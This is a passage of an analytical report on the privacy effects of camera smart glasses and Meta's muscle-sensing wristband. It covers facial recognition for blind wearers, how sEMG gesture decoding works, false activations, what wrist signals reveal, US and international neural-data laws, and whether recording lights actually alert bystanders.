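By Bosworth's account, however, these users want only to know which of their acquaintances are present. That calls for a small gallery, ideally of friends who have agreed to be in it, and software that discards the faceprint of anyone who does not match. The software would still briefly measure strangers' faces, much as a microphone waiting for its wake phrase processes their speech. The design that WIRED found also provided for storing unrecognised faces, which a blind wearer does not need in order to find a friend.

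Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* describes an internal document in which Meta planned to release Name Tag at a conference for the blind before offering it to the general public. Blind users may well want the feature, but Meta may also have seen them as the easiest group to introduce it with. Their need does not justify giving everyone else the same function, or building a gallery from every public Instagram account.

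Even a gallery that contains only the wearer's acquaintances can harm someone. A violent man's gallery could include the partner who left him, and his glasses could recognize her in a crowd where he would have missed her, then record the time and place. If people had to agree to be in the gallery and could withdraw, she could remove herself, but that would protect her only if he could not add her again from an old photograph.

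Wrong names do more harm to wearers who are blind or have memory loss. Someone who can see and remember faces will usually notice that the agent has mistaken a barista for a cousin. A blind wearer may have to rely on the person's voice, and a wearer with memory loss may not be able to check at all, so either might tell a stranger something meant for family. A stricter threshold, which keeps the agent silent when a match is doubtful, would often be better for them, even though the agent would name fewer of their friends.

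## How a wristband turns muscle signals into commands

Most wearers start their assistant by speaking or touching the frame. Buyers of Meta's Ray-Ban Display glasses can also do it by moving a finger, using the Meta Neural Band, a wristband that UploadVR reports comes with the glasses. The band measures the electrical activity of muscles through the skin, a technique called surface electromyography (sEMG). Software then infers which command the wearer means to give, which researchers call intent decoding.

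### From the spinal cord to the skin

A pinch of thumb and finger begins in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls voluntary movement. Nerve cells there send electrical impulses down the spinal cord to motor neurons, which carry the command to the muscles. Each motor neuron and the group of muscle fibres it controls form a motor unit. When the neuron fires, an impulse runs along all of its fibres and makes them contract. A harder pinch brings in more motor units and makes them fire faster.

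Some of this electrical activity reaches the skin. Most of the muscles that bend and straighten the fingers lie in the forearm and pull on tendons that run through the wrist, so a wristband picks up signals from many of them at once. It records a mixture of signals from many motor units, blurred by the tissue between the muscles and the skin. This mixture is still far easier to measure than brain activity through the skull, because each impulse from one nerve cell sets off many muscle fibres.

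*A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (2025) describes a research wristband that Kaifosh, Reardon and their colleagues built at Meta's Reality Labs. Its 48 metal pins press against the skin and form 16 measuring channels, each of which samples the voltage 2,000 times a second.

To recognise gestures, the software first filters out slow changes in voltage, such as those from the band shifting on the arm. A neural network then processes the signal in short stretches, combining each with earlier ones. It gives a probability 200 times a second for each of nine events: a press and a release of the index finger against the thumb, the same two for the middle finger, a tap of the thumb, and thumb swipes in four directions. In the tests with users, a probability above 0.5 counted as a gesture.

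### What the signal contains

Meta's *Human-Computer Input via a Wrist-Based sEMG Wearable* (2025) states that the technique detects only muscle activation and cannot read a person's "inner thoughts". Meta has an interest in reassuring people, but the physiology supports the claim. If the wearer in the café thinks the barista looks tired and does nothing about it, no command goes to the hand and the band has nothing to measure.

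The signal contains much more than gestures. The same muscles work when the wearer lifts a cup, grips a steering wheel or types, and the band has to measure all of it to find the occasional pinch. Researchers can already recognise touch-typing from muscle signals, according to *Neuromotor Hierarchy Network* (2026). Muscle signals can even reflect what a person expects. *HumanCOIN* (2026) cites studies in which people's forearm muscles tensed to suit an object's expected weight before it left the table.

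In an interview published by Meta (2026), a member of the research team said that measuring muscles means "reading out the neural signals that are passing to these muscles". This is compatible with the white paper, since the signals have already left the brain. Whether they also reveal something about the wearer's health or identity depends on what else someone looks for in them.

### How well it works for new users

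Muscle signals vary so much between people that one person's pinch can differ as much from another person's pinch as from a swipe. Kaifosh and Reardon trained a separate gesture model for each of 100 people, and for 98% of them, their own model worked better than anyone else's. Even the same person's signal changes when the band shifts slightly, and *From Muscle to Text with MyoText* (2026) describes these changes as substantial.

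The Reality Labs team dealt with this by recording a very large number of people, who took the band off and put it back on between sessions. As instructed, the participants moved a cursor by bending the wrist, made the finger and thumb gestures listed above, and wrote text with their fingers held as if gripping a pen. The team then tested the resulting decoders, without adjusting them to each person, on people who had never used one for that task.

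| Task | People recorded for training and offline tests | New users tested | Median result with the band | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor control | 162 | 17 | 1.51 seconds per target | 0.68 seconds with a laptop trackpad |
| Gestures | 4,900 | 24 | 0.88 gestures a second | 1.45 a second with a game controller |
| Handwriting | 6,627 | 20 | 20.9 words a minute | 25.1 words a minute writing on a surface with a finger |

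All the new users completed every trial, even though the device needed no calibration for gestures or handwriting. The cursor task began with a few wrist movements to set the range. When the task called for a particular gesture, 89 to 95% of the gestures the decoder registered were the correct one, depending on the gesture. A separate group doing the same task with a game controller also made mistakes, so some of the errors came from people making the wrong gesture. The wristband is slower than ordinary devices. Phone typists, for example, reach about 36 words a minute.

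These results come from supervised laboratory sessions. About 80% of the handwriting group needed coaching at first, because they wrote letters slowly and the decoder often missed them. Participants could also erase wrong characters before submitting a phrase, so the final text had fewer errors than the decoder made.

Adding more people to the training data improves the decoder, but by less and less. For handwriting, the team fitted this formula to the percentage of characters that the decoder got wrong on recordings of people it had not trained on:

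error = 2.1 + 26.1 × *N*^−0.36 + 3.6 × *D*^−4.04

*N* is the number of training participants in hundreds, and *D* is the model's size in millions of parameters. For the largest model, the last term is practically zero. With 6,527 participants, the formula gives an error of about 8%, of which 5.8 points come from the term that depends on *N*. Halving those 5.8 points would take almost seven times as many people, or about 45,000.

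Personal calibration takes less data. The team continued training the handwriting model separately for each of 40 people outside the training group, using 20 minutes of that person's data, which improved median performance by 16%. For the best model, the typical gain was about 8%, and 88% of people gained something. People the general model served worst tended to gain most. But a model tuned to one person usually became worse for everyone else.

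According to *LiteEMG-FM* (2026), most existing muscle-sensing systems fail to generalise in real-world use, and users can rarely supply enough labelled data to calibrate them. Meta trained its commercial band on an unusually large number of people so that it would work out of the box. The band decodes the signals on the device, according to Meta's *EMG wearables*, so the raw muscle signal stays off Meta's servers during decoding. If the decoded command is a question for the assistant, however, the question still goes to the cloud.

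### Whether the band detects intent before movement

Meta's page on the technology describes the band as detecting signals based on "what users intend to do". In this field, "intent" usually means the gesture a person is trying to make at that moment, not an action they have yet to begin. *ReactEMG Stroke* (2026), for example, asked participants to open or close a hand on cue and used those cues to label the muscle recordings.

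The electrical signal comes slightly before the movement, because a muscle takes time to build up force after its fibres fire. *Estimation of Motor Unit Parameters from Surface Electromyograms using an Informed Autoencoder* (2026) puts this lag at several tens of milliseconds up to about 100. *Myoelectric Control for Upper-Limb Exoskeletons* (2026) adds that the lag varies with the muscle and the conditions, so engineers can't assume a fixed value.

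Muscle signals begin before the movement they cause, but decoding can take long enough to cancel that lead. Kaifosh and Reardon trained their gesture decoder to respond 100 milliseconds after the moment they assigned to each gesture, to give it more of the signal. The speeds they measured therefore reflect quick recognition of gestures that people were already making.

*EVFormer* (2026) describes a model that estimates hand posture from camera images and the preceding 200 milliseconds of muscle signals, but cautions that this does not amount to predicting intentions in advance. That would be hard to show, because a proper test would have to define intention, for example as the direction of a movement that has not started, and give the model only data from before the prediction. Even filtering the signal can mix in later data and make a model appear to predict the movement.

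Earlier signs of an action exist outside the wrist muscles. *HumanCOIN* cites research on the readiness potential, a slow build-up of brain activity that precedes voluntary movement by hundreds of milliseconds. It also notes that people's eyes reach an object before their hand does. Detecting these signs takes electrodes on the head or an eye tracker, and the signs only indicate a movement that is about to happen. None of this work shows that a wristband can predict a decision, such as whether the wearer will film the barista.

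There is better evidence that the band can work without visible movement. A muscle can contract without moving anything, as when a finger presses against a desk. Kaifosh and Reardon also detected what were probably the impulses of single motor units while one participant tensed the thumb or little finger very slightly. But that person kept the effort so small by watching a live display of the signal, and the users in the table made ordinary pinches, swipes and writing movements. The experiment shows that the band is sensitive enough to detect an almost invisible contraction, but not that people could control their glasses that way all day.

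### Commands that bystanders cannot notice

The wearer of a wristband can give commands without speaking or raising a hand, so bystanders lose those cues. A reviewer for UploadVR started a video by pinching index finger and thumb, which pressed a record button that only the wearer could see. According to heise online's *Meta turns the wrist into a computer interface*, tiny gestures are enough and the hand can stay in a trouser pocket. The band confirms a gesture with a vibration that only the wearer can feel.

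Handwriting also lets the wearer question the AI without speaking. Meta's *CES 2026* (2026) announced the feature in January, and Meta's help page describes using it for short replies to messages, in English in the United States. By the summer, Multiplayer.it's *Scrivere nell'aria senza parlare* (2026) reported written commands to the AI, and Ubergizmo's *Ray-Ban Display* (2026) described using the feature to interact with the AI silently. According to Android Central's *Small gesture*, the wearer rests the wrist on a hard surface and prints the letters with a finger, and Meta AI corrects the errors.

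The wearer in the café could therefore write "what is she reading?" on the table with a finger and get the answer on the display. The woman at the next table would have heard a spoken question and might have objected, but a finger moving on a tabletop looks like fidgeting. She has to rely on the recording light, which has its own problems.

Silent control also helps protect the wearer's privacy, since a question spoken aloud in a waiting room can reveal something personal, and it spares train passengers from sitting among people talking to their glasses. An overheard command was never a request for permission, and many bystanders would not have understood it, but it did let some of them know that a device was listening.

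Banning muscle sensors would not bring this cue back. *A Comparative Study of EMG- and IMU-based Gesture Recognition* (2025) found that motion sensors could replace muscle sensors for recognising static gestures in a laboratory. Meta notes on its page about the technology that the accelerometers typically used for motion sensing miss the finger movements of tapping and typing. Still, a band with only motion sensors might recognise enough gestures to start a camera unnoticed.

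### Commands the wearer did not mean to give

Some everyday hand movements look like commands. Meta warns buyers that gesturing may unintentionally wake the display, turn on music or activate Meta AI.

In *On-Demand Myoelectric Control Using Wake Gestures to Eliminate False Activations*, Eddy, Campbell and colleagues (2024) tested how often everyday movements trigger false commands when there is no safeguard. They had 20 people wear an older muscle-sensing armband while walking, writing, typing, using a phone and driving in a simulator. An always-on decoder for four hand and wrist gestures detected one of them more than half the time in every activity except walking. Ignoring the decoder's less confident guesses barely helped.

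The researchers then added a wake gesture, a finger snap that switches the controls on and off much as a wake phrase does for a voice assistant. Eighteen of the 20 participants had no false triggers, but the system missed 19% of real snaps in one task and 25% in the other, excluding two people with unusual results. Participants generally preferred repeating a snap to undoing a command they had not given. Bystanders would also prefer missed snaps to false triggers, since a missed command records nobody. One participant disliked the noise of the snap and suggested a more discreet gesture, but the noise would alert bystanders.

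Even a highly accurate detector can trigger falsely many times a day. The snap detector checked the signal 20 times a second, or about 1.15 million times in 16 waking hours. If it were right 99.9% of the time, it would make more than 1,000 errors a day.

Suppose, for illustration, that a much better band makes 0.2 false detections an hour. That is 3.2 over a 16-hour day, or one in 360,000 checks at the same checking rate. If false detections occur at random, the chance of at least one during an hour in the café is 1 − *e*^−0.2, or about 18%.

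Most of these errors would be harmless, such as starting a song or lighting up the display, but some could start a capture. A stray pinch might press the record button if the wearer had left the camera view open, or a stray gesture might wake the assistant just as somebody says something that sounds like a question. If one false detection in 20 led to a capture, a wearer would make an unintended capture about every six days, and 100,000 such wearers would make about 16,000 a day.

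The true false-detection rate for Meta's band could be much lower or higher, and short trials measure it poorly. Eddy and colleagues recorded 20 minutes of everyday activity per person. At 0.2 false detections an hour, only about one person in 15 would have had one in that time. Kaifosh and Reardon prepared their decoder for everyday movement by devoting about a third of its gesture training data to other actions, such as snapping fingers or typing. Measuring the resulting false-detection rate would take many days of ordinary wear.

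The wearer also can't ask for consent before an accidental capture, because nobody decided to make it. The vibration may alert the wearer, who can then stop the recording and tell the barista. If the wearer misses the vibration, neither of them will know about the recording.

### People who cannot easily move a hand

Muscle sensing helped people with disabilities long before it controlled glasses. Eddy and colleagues trace its use in powered artificial limbs to the 1960s. Early systems assigned one muscle to opening the hand and the opposing muscle to closing it. To switch to another movement, such as turning the wrist, the user had to tense both muscles at once. This was tiring, caused false activations and led some people to abandon the device. Since 2003, engineers have increasingly used pattern recognition, which lets a person control the limb by trying to make the movement itself. This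 works because the muscles that remain in the forearm still respond when someone tries to close a missing hand.

Someone whose arm ends above the wrist would need electrodes higher on the arm instead of a wristband, and probably a decoder trained on signals from there.

The same principle helps some people with paralysis. Meta's white paper cites preliminary research in which people with spinal cord injuries and paralysed hands still produced measurable muscle activity at the wrist when they tried to move. Their injuries had presumably left some motor neurons connected to the brain. If no command reaches the muscle, the band has nothing to detect.

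*Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) describes two users who controlled a mobile robot at home. One attempted 23 gestures and the other 10, and the researchers then chose the gestures whose signals were easiest to tell apart for each person. A standard set of pinches and swipes might have excluded both users. *ReactEMG Stroke* adapted a model trained on more than 650 able-bodied people to three people with long-term effects of a stroke. In *Decoding hand and wrist movement intention from chronic stroke survivors with hemiparesis*, Meyers, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) used a forearm sleeve with 150 electrodes, far more than a consumer band has.

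These studies show that decoding can work for people with serious impairments, usually with equipment or training fitted to each person. It is less certain that a mass-market band will work for them. Kaifosh and Reardon trained their band's models on able-bodied people and say it is unclear whether the models will work for patients, though they consider early work promising.

The evidence is even thinner for people with tremor. A band could help someone who struggles to press a small button on a frame or a phone, if it could distinguish a pinch from the shaking. A tremor is a series of muscle contractions, so it could also trigger commands by accident. *Neurotremor* (2025) reports slightly less tremor with a device that supports the arm, but its 12 volunteers were healthy.

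For a person who can neither speak clearly nor lift a hand to the frame, a small muscle contraction may be the only practical way to use the glasses. Requiring a spoken command to start every recording would protect the barista but disadvantage that person. If the glasses instead made a sound when they started recording, the barista would hear it however the wearer gave the command.

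## What muscle signals reveal about the wearer and who may use them

Besides decoding commands, researchers have used muscle recordings to tell people apart, infer what they are typing and study diseases of the nervous system. A muscle-sensing wristband can therefore reveal information about its wearer, who, unlike bystanders, chose to put it on.

### Telling wearers apart

People's muscle signals differ partly because their muscles, fat and bones differ, and this makes a new wearer's gestures hard to decode. In *Open Access Dataset for Electromyography based Multi-code Biometric Authentication*, Pradhan, He and Jiang (2022) tested whether a computer can use the differences between people's signals to check who someone is. They recorded 43 people making hand and wrist gestures on three days over four weeks. Earlier research had relied on single sessions, which cannot show whether a person's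 signal stays recognisable from day to day.

Such a system can reject the right person or accept the wrong one, and the equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where both mistakes are equally common. Its median was 1.7% with electrodes on the forearm and 2.5% with electrodes on the wrist. At 2.5%, the system would reject one in 40 attempts by the owner and accept one in 40 attempts by strangers.

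Picking an unknown person out of a crowd is harder, as it is with faces. If a search compared one recording with those of 100 other people, and each comparison had an independent 2.5% chance of a false match, it would return at least one wrong name 92% of the time. A company could probably do better by combining the many gestures a wearer makes in a day. Meta has little reason to try, because it already knows whose account the band belongs to. Identification matters more for recordings shared without names, since someone could match them to a named recording of the same person.

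### Reading what someone types

*My(o) Armband Leaks Passwords* (2021) describes an attack that infers what someone types from the signals of the Myo, a muscle-sensing armband once sold to consumers. The researchers collected more than 310,000 keystrokes from 37 volunteers and tested their software on people it had not trained on. It detected keystrokes with a balanced accuracy of about 76%, against 50% for guessing. For passwords, the right key was among its top three guesses about 32% of the time, compared with about 6% for three random guesses among the 52 possible keys.

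If each character independently had a 32% chance of being among the guesses, all eight characters of a password would be among them about once in 9,000 attempts. People type the same password repeatedly, though, so an attacker could combine many recordings.

Ordinary text is easier to decode because a language model can correct mistakes. In *emg2qwerty* (2024), Sivakumar, Seely and colleagues at Meta recorded 108 people touch-typing with a research band on each wrist. Their decoder got about half the characters wrong for a new typist, but fewer than one in ten after they tuned it to that person and added a language model. The band Meta sells is worn on one wrist, so it would miss the other hand's keystrokes. Reading typing from it would also require the detailed muscle signal, since the gesture decoder passes on only commands and handwriting.

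### Fatigue and disease

When someone holds a muscle tense until it tires, impulses travel more slowly along its fibres and the signal shifts towards lower frequencies. Ergonomics researchers have long used this shift to measure muscle fatigue in laboratories. It is easiest to see while a person keeps up a steady force, but the wearer in the café lifts a cup, types and pinches, and each of these movements also changes the signal. Forearm fatigue is also poor evidence of mental fatigue.

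Some neurological diseases also leave traces in muscle signals. In amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which destroys motor neurons, muscle fibres twitch on their own, and researchers have detected the twitches with grids of electrodes on the skin. The resting tremor of Parkinson's disease appears in muscle recordings as about four to six bursts a second. But finding a pattern in diagnosed patients is much easier than finding one undiagnosed patient among thousands of healthy wearers, some of whom shake because of coffee or nerves.

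The evidence for early detection at the wrist is stronger for motion sensors than for muscle electrodes. Schalkamp and colleagues (2023) analysed recordings from about 100,000 people in Britain who had worn a motion sensor for a week. People later diagnosed with Parkinson's were already moving less up to seven years before diagnosis. Meta's band also contains motion sensors, so a law that covered only its muscle electrodes might miss the data more clearly shown to reveal disease.

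### What Meta keeps from the band

Meta's *Wrist Input Privacy Notice* (2026), in effect since 24 September, says that software on the band detects gestures, including handwriting, by combining muscle signals with accelerometer and gyroscope readings. The notice gives the most detail about bug reports. A wearer who reports a fault may have to repeat gestures or handwrite words, and the sensor recordings then go to Meta's servers.

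Meta links these recordings to the wearer's account and keeps them until the wearer deletes them or closes the account. It uses them to fix the fault and to improve and develop its products. A wearer who wants a faulty band fixed may not expect Meta to use the recordings for product development, and the notice describes no way to allow their use for the repair alone.

Meta does not say in the notice whether it keeps muscle signals from ordinary use. The most natural reading is that they stay on the band, since Meta specifies bug reports as the case in which it receives them. But decoding on the device doesn't guarantee this, because a device can process a signal and also upload a copy.

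Future advances in analysis make storing muscle signals riskier. Cathy Kipp, who sponsored Colorado's neural data law, asked in The Colorado Sun (2025) "what can you read from it five years from now". A recording that Meta keeps today to fix a missed pinch gesture could later show a tremor that nobody was looking for.

### Proposed rights over the mind

In *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (2017), the ethicist Marcello Ienca and the legal scholar Roberto Andorno proposed four rights. Mental privacy would protect people from having information taken from their brains without permission, and cognitive liberty would let them use or refuse neurotechnology. Mental integrity would protect the brain from harmful interference, and psychological continuity would protect a person's sense of identity from being changed. A band that measures muscle signals without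 stimulating nerves mainly raises issues of mental privacy and cognitive liberty.

The same year, Rafael Yuste, Sara Goering and colleagues set out their own list in *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI*: privacy and consent, agency and identity, augmentation, and bias. They wanted neural data to stay private by default, so that a company would need explicit agreement before sharing it. They also warned that data from willing people, combined with internet searches and fitness records, could support conclusions about people who had refused to share anything.

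Nita Farahany, a legal scholar and philosopher, makes cognitive liberty the central idea of *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023). She defines it as self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences, including mental privacy, freedom of thought, and a right to use the technology. That right matters to someone whose only practical way to control a pair of glasses is a tiny muscle contraction, because a ban on sensitive sensors would take that control away.

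These proposals started from brain data, so they fit a wristband poorly. In *Beyond Neural Data* (2024), Patrick Magee, Ienca and Farahany proposed a broader category, "cognitive biometric data", which covers neural data and any other bodily data that someone can use to infer mental states. On their view, a guess about the wearer's mood deserves the same protection whether it comes from a headband, a pulse sensor or a camera watching their eyes. Cohen and Halassa (2026) support the premise from neuroscience in *The brain is overrated, part 2*, arguing that everyday wearables can often read the mind more easily through the body than through the brain.

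### Whether neural data needs its own category

Many critics accept that such inferences can be harmful but doubt that the law should single out data from the nervous system. Victory (2025) observes in *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* that nerves take part in nearly everything a body does, so a broad definition could turn the movements of a computer mouse into neural data. A narrow definition leaves out heart rate, breathing and speech, which can reveal the same emotions. Singling out neural data may also lead people to overestimate machines' ability to read minds.

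The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026), by the researcher José M. Muñoz, similarly proposes regulating uses. This is persuasive for a wristband, because the signal from a pinch that pauses a song is no more intimate than a button press, but the same few seconds of signal become medical information once someone searches them for signs of disease.

A defender of the category can reply that use is hard to police after a company has collected the data. The wearer cannot see what the recording contains, leave out the revealing parts or predict later analyses. A rule that applies at collection is easier to enforce, because an inspector only has to show that the company kept the signal. Solove (2026) takes a middle position in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*. He considers protection for neural data necessary but far from sufficient, and criticises laws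 that leave out the peripheral nervous system, the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord.

The two approaches can work together. Strict limits on keeping raw muscle signals would deal with unknown future uses, and limits on inference would also cover the motion sensor, microphone and camera. Neither would require wearers to sign a special form before using basic controls, such as pausing a song.

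### Which laws count a wrist signal

American states have written most of the neural data laws, and small differences in wording determine whether those laws cover a wristband. The table shows the legal position in December 2026. The definitions for the first four laws come from Victory's comparison.

| Text | Status | Does a wrist muscle signal count? |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado HB 24-1058 | In force since August 2024 | Yes, but only if the company uses it, or intends to, for identification |
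| California SB 1223 | In force since January 2025 | Probably, with stricter rules only when a company infers characteristics from it |
| Montana SB 163 | In force since October 2025 | Doubtful, because the law excludes "motor activity" |
| Connecticut SB 1295 | Mostly in force since July 2026 | Not under the 2025 wording, which covers only the brain and spinal cord |
| Vermont S.71 | Signed, takes effect in January 2028 | Depends on whether Vermont copied Connecticut's definition |
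| California AB 1883 | Signed in September 2026, not yet in force | Probably, but the law binds only employers |
| Federal MIND Act | Proposed, not enacted | Probably |
| UNESCO recommendation | Adopted in November 2025, not binding | Probably |

California defines neural data as information "generated by measuring the activity of a consumer's central or peripheral nervous system". The motor neurons that drive the hand run through the peripheral nervous system, but the band's electrodes pick up impulses in muscle fibres, which are not nerves. A company could therefore argue that it measures only a physical effect of nerve activity. But each impulse in a motor neuron normally triggers one in the muscle fibres it controls, so the band records the nerve's activity indirectly. A member of Meta's research team has described the technique as reading out neural signals.

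The argument is harder to win in Montana, which excludes the "downstream physical effects" of neural activity and gives motor activity as an example. Victory notes that the legislature added neural data to a genetic privacy law, whose duties may apply only to companies that handle genetic data or sell genetic tests.

Even where the law covers the muscle signal, its strict rules may not apply to gesture control. Colorado's apply only when the data is used to identify the wearer, and California's only when it is used to infer the wearer's characteristics. Decoding a pinch does not identify the wearer and arguably infers no characteristics. Colorado's rules would apply if the wearer used the band to unlock an account in the way Pradhan and colleagues tested. The company would then need to get consent without manipulative design, and either renew it every 24 months or give the wearer a way to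 manage it, according to Bass, Berry & Sims, an American law firm. In California the main protections are rights to see, correct and delete the data and to limit its use, as Collins (2026) told Vermont legislators in *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*.

Connecticut's position may have changed. A state senator reported that two further bills, SB 4 and SB 5, had become law, according to LexBlog (2026). An early version of SB 5 listed neural data as sensitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States*. LexBlog also describes Vermont's law as largely tracking Connecticut's 2025 text. Vermont separately enacted H.814 in May 2026, which declares rights to neural data privacy and freedom of thought, according to Downs Rachlin Martin's *Data Privacy, Technology and AI*.

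Bills in other states may widen the differences. Cooley (2026) lists bills in Alabama that would cover the peripheral nervous system, and bills in Illinois that would exclude motor activity, as Montana does. In *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream*, Pluribus News counted five states with neural data laws by mid-2026. Neither Alabama nor Illinois was among them, and a Delaware bill was awaiting the governor's signature.

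Senator Chuck Schumer introduced the MIND Act in September 2025, according to Health Tech World's *Unesco adopts global standards on neurotech 'wild west'* (2025). The bill's definition of neural data covers the peripheral nervous system, and its sponsors also wanted regulators to consider data such as heart rate and eye movements. The bill would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to study the subject, so it would not by itself give wearers new rights. For now, the FTC can act case by case against unfair or deceptive practices, as Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*.

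UNESCO's recommendation has the widest scope. It covers data about the nervous system and other data that allow inferences about mental states, such as eye tracking and skin conductance. According to a brochure by three of UNESCO's national commissions, states should require explicit opt-in or another legal basis for handling such data. The brochure does not mention muscle sensors at the wrist, but their readings seem to count as data about the nervous system, and would also count as data about mental states if someone used them to judge stress. The recommendation is not legally binding, though Inside Privacy suggests that it could shape later legislation, as UNESCO's earlier text on AI did in the EU.

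### The wearer's contract and the bystander's lack of one

A wearer can read Meta's notice, decline the band or send it back, though this choice is often a poor one. Few buyers read the terms, and nobody can negotiate them. Someone who has already paid for the glasses has a reason to accept whatever terms appear during setup. The Neurorights Foundation, which Yuste helped to found, reviewed 30 consumer neurotechnology companies and found that all but one had unrestricted access to users' brain data, according to Huxiu's *科技巨头想收割你的大脑* (2026). A buyer who disliked such terms would have had few alternatives.

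Chile's Supreme Court has held that a user's acceptance of a company's terms does not settle whether the company may use their brain recordings. Guido Girardi, a former senator, bought a brain-sensing headset from the American company Emotiv and chose the free licence. Muñoz, who helped write a brief supporting Girardi, explains that the licence terms let Emotiv keep the recordings and share them for purposes Girardi had never specifically approved. Deleting the account did not remove the recordings from the company's cloud. In August 2023 the court ruled that Emotiv had violated Girardi's constitutional rights.

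An employer can put more pressure on a wearer to consent than a setup screen can. If a warehouse issues wristbands to its staff, a worker who refuses one may lose the job. UNESCO's text would allow neurotechnology at work only if workers freely opt in and can stop at any time. California's AB 1883 goes further and, once in force, will prohibit AI surveillance tools that collect neural data or infer emotions, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *California Passes New AI Regulations for the Workplace* (2026). Regulators or courts may have to decide whether a band issued only to control glasses is a surveillance tool.

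The barista has no terms to accept or refuse. Girardi knew which company held the recordings and could name it in court, but the barista may not know that the customer's glasses have a camera, let alone who made them. Protecting the wearer's muscle signals also doesn't protect the people the wearer asks about. If the wearer handwrites a question about the woman at the next table, even the strictest neural data law would protect only the data on the wearer's finger movements.

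The definitions exclude bystanders in another way. Suppose the glasses film the barista's hand shaking and the agent suggests Parkinson's disease. California's definition would probably cover a wristband's recording of the same tremor in the wearer, but it excludes information "inferred from nonneural information", such as a video. The barista would have to rely on other privacy rules for protection against the agent's guess, which was made without their knowledge.

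Some rules for neural data would still work well for bystanders. Illinois's HB 5179, a bill that Cooley describes, would forbid a company to store neural data without the person's consent. Applied to bystanders, that rule would protect people who never contact the company, because it would have to delete their data unless they consented. The bill would also give companies 30 days to delete data after someone withdraws consent and require them to pass the instruction on to third parties. That part would be less useful to the barista, who would first have to learn that the data existed and then prove which face or voice was theirs.

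Limits on what a device may infer can also work without contacting the bystander. AB 1883 will stop a café owner from using AI surveillance with any sensor to judge a barista's mood, but it will not apply to a customer who does the same. A wider rule could require manufacturers to prevent their assistants from guessing the health or emotions of people who have not agreed to it. A company could apply that rule to everyone in view without knowing their names.

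Such a rule would be hard to write precisely. Solove (2026) argues in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* that AI can derive sensitive facts from combinations of ordinary ones, so it is nearly impossible to decide in advance which data are sensitive. An assistant that refused to diagnose the barista could still list the days they missed work and describe the headscarf, leaving the wearer to draw the conclusion. To prevent that, a rule would have to limit how long the agent remembers anything about the barista.

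## Whether recording lights and sounds tell people they are being recorded

Bystanders can turn away, leave or ask the wearer to stop only if they know a device is recording. To let them know, manufacturers mostly rely on a recording indicator, usually a small white light on the front of the frame.

A recording light informs bystanders only if they can see it, notice it, understand what it means, and do all this early enough to act. If each of these four steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, the light would inform only about 41% of bystanders.

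### Tests of whether people can see the light

Meta's first camera glasses, sold from 2021, had a recording light 0.9 millimetres across. After the Irish data protection authority criticised the light, Meta enlarged it to 2 millimetres for the 2023 glasses, about five times the area. From five metres away, a 2-millimetre light still looks only slightly larger than the smallest detail a person with normal sight can make out, so whether anyone sees it depends largely on how much brighter it is than its surroundings.

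Hamburg's data protection authority tested the light on both generations of Ray-Ban Meta glasses. According to PPC Land, the first-generation light flashes brightly for about one second for a photo and alternates between dim and bright during a video. The second-generation light alternates between off and bright, and the authority found this stronger contrast somewhat easier to see. On both models, the light was practically invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight. It worked only for people who stood close to the wearer and looked almost straight at the frame.

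Germany's Federal Network Agency came to the opposite view when it had to decide whether German law bans the glasses as disguised cameras. Nicolaus (2026) reports in *Debatte um Smart Glasses* that the agency inspected several models at various distances and in various lighting, and concluded that a bystander could clearly tell they were on camera from up to five metres away. The agency has not released its records and has no plans to. Hamburg's report does not give the distances and angles it used, so outsiders can't tell whether the two tested similar conditions.

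Thomas Schwenke, a data protection lawyer who disagrees with the agency, posted a video in August 2026 of himself recording with the glasses. One viewer complained that the light was sometimes impossible to see even when they looked for it, and the comment got nearly 2,000 likes. Viewers saw the light through a second camera and on a screen, so their reactions are weak evidence of what they would have seen in the street.

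### Lights that people overlook

A passer-by, unlike an inspector, doesn't know that there is a light or where to look for it. Meta defends its choice of a light by citing laptop cameras, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks camera on AI glasses if LED light is destroyed*. In *Somebody's Watching Me?* (2015), Portnoff, Lee and colleagues measured how many people noticed the light beside a webcam. Of the people working on the computer, 45% noticed it, compared with 5% of those who sat in front of the computer but worked on paper. When the researchers tried a symbol on the screen instead, the figures rose to 93% and 59%.

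The laptop users sat within arm's reach of the light for a whole task, whereas a stranger on the pavement passes the wearer in seconds. But people look at the face of whoever they are talking to, so a friend across a café table probably has a better chance of noticing a light there than the laptop users had of noticing theirs.

The recording light is easier to see in a dark, crowded bar, but people out with friends have little reason to look closely at a stranger's glasses. University of Oxford's *Meta glasses privacy protections neglect those being watched* (2026) describes a growing trend of posting "nightlife content", secret recordings of women in public places, and argues that the women's only hope is to notice a small flashing light. Nicolaus reports two documented cases in Germany in which someone allegedly filmed women secretly with smart glasses, one beside the Alster in Hamburg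 and one at the Oktoberfest in Munich.

*Beyond LED Status Lights* (Koelle, Wolf and Boll, 2018) started from the hypothesis that a status light on a body-worn camera is too hard to notice and understand, and not secure or trustworthy enough. Experts in eight design sessions produced eight physical designs for alerting people to such a camera, and 12 specialists in interface design assessed them. The study gathered expert judgements and did not measure what bystanders noticed. Neither it nor the German inspections can show how many unsuspecting people would spot the light on a stranger's glasses, but a fairly simple street experiment could.

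### What the light leaves out

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* that some people who notice the light don't know what it means. Meta has been running an advertising campaign to explain it, according to TNW's *Meta’s glasses now stop recording if you cover the LED*. If the campaign works, people will learn that a blinking light means the wearer is saving a photo or video, but they may also wrongly conclude that no light means the camera is off.

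Hamburg found that the second-generation glasses show no light when the wearer asks the assistant about something in view. The first-generation glasses glow dimly. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) attributes this difference to the architecture of the older device. A bystander who has learned to recognise the dim glow will therefore be misled by the second-generation glasses.

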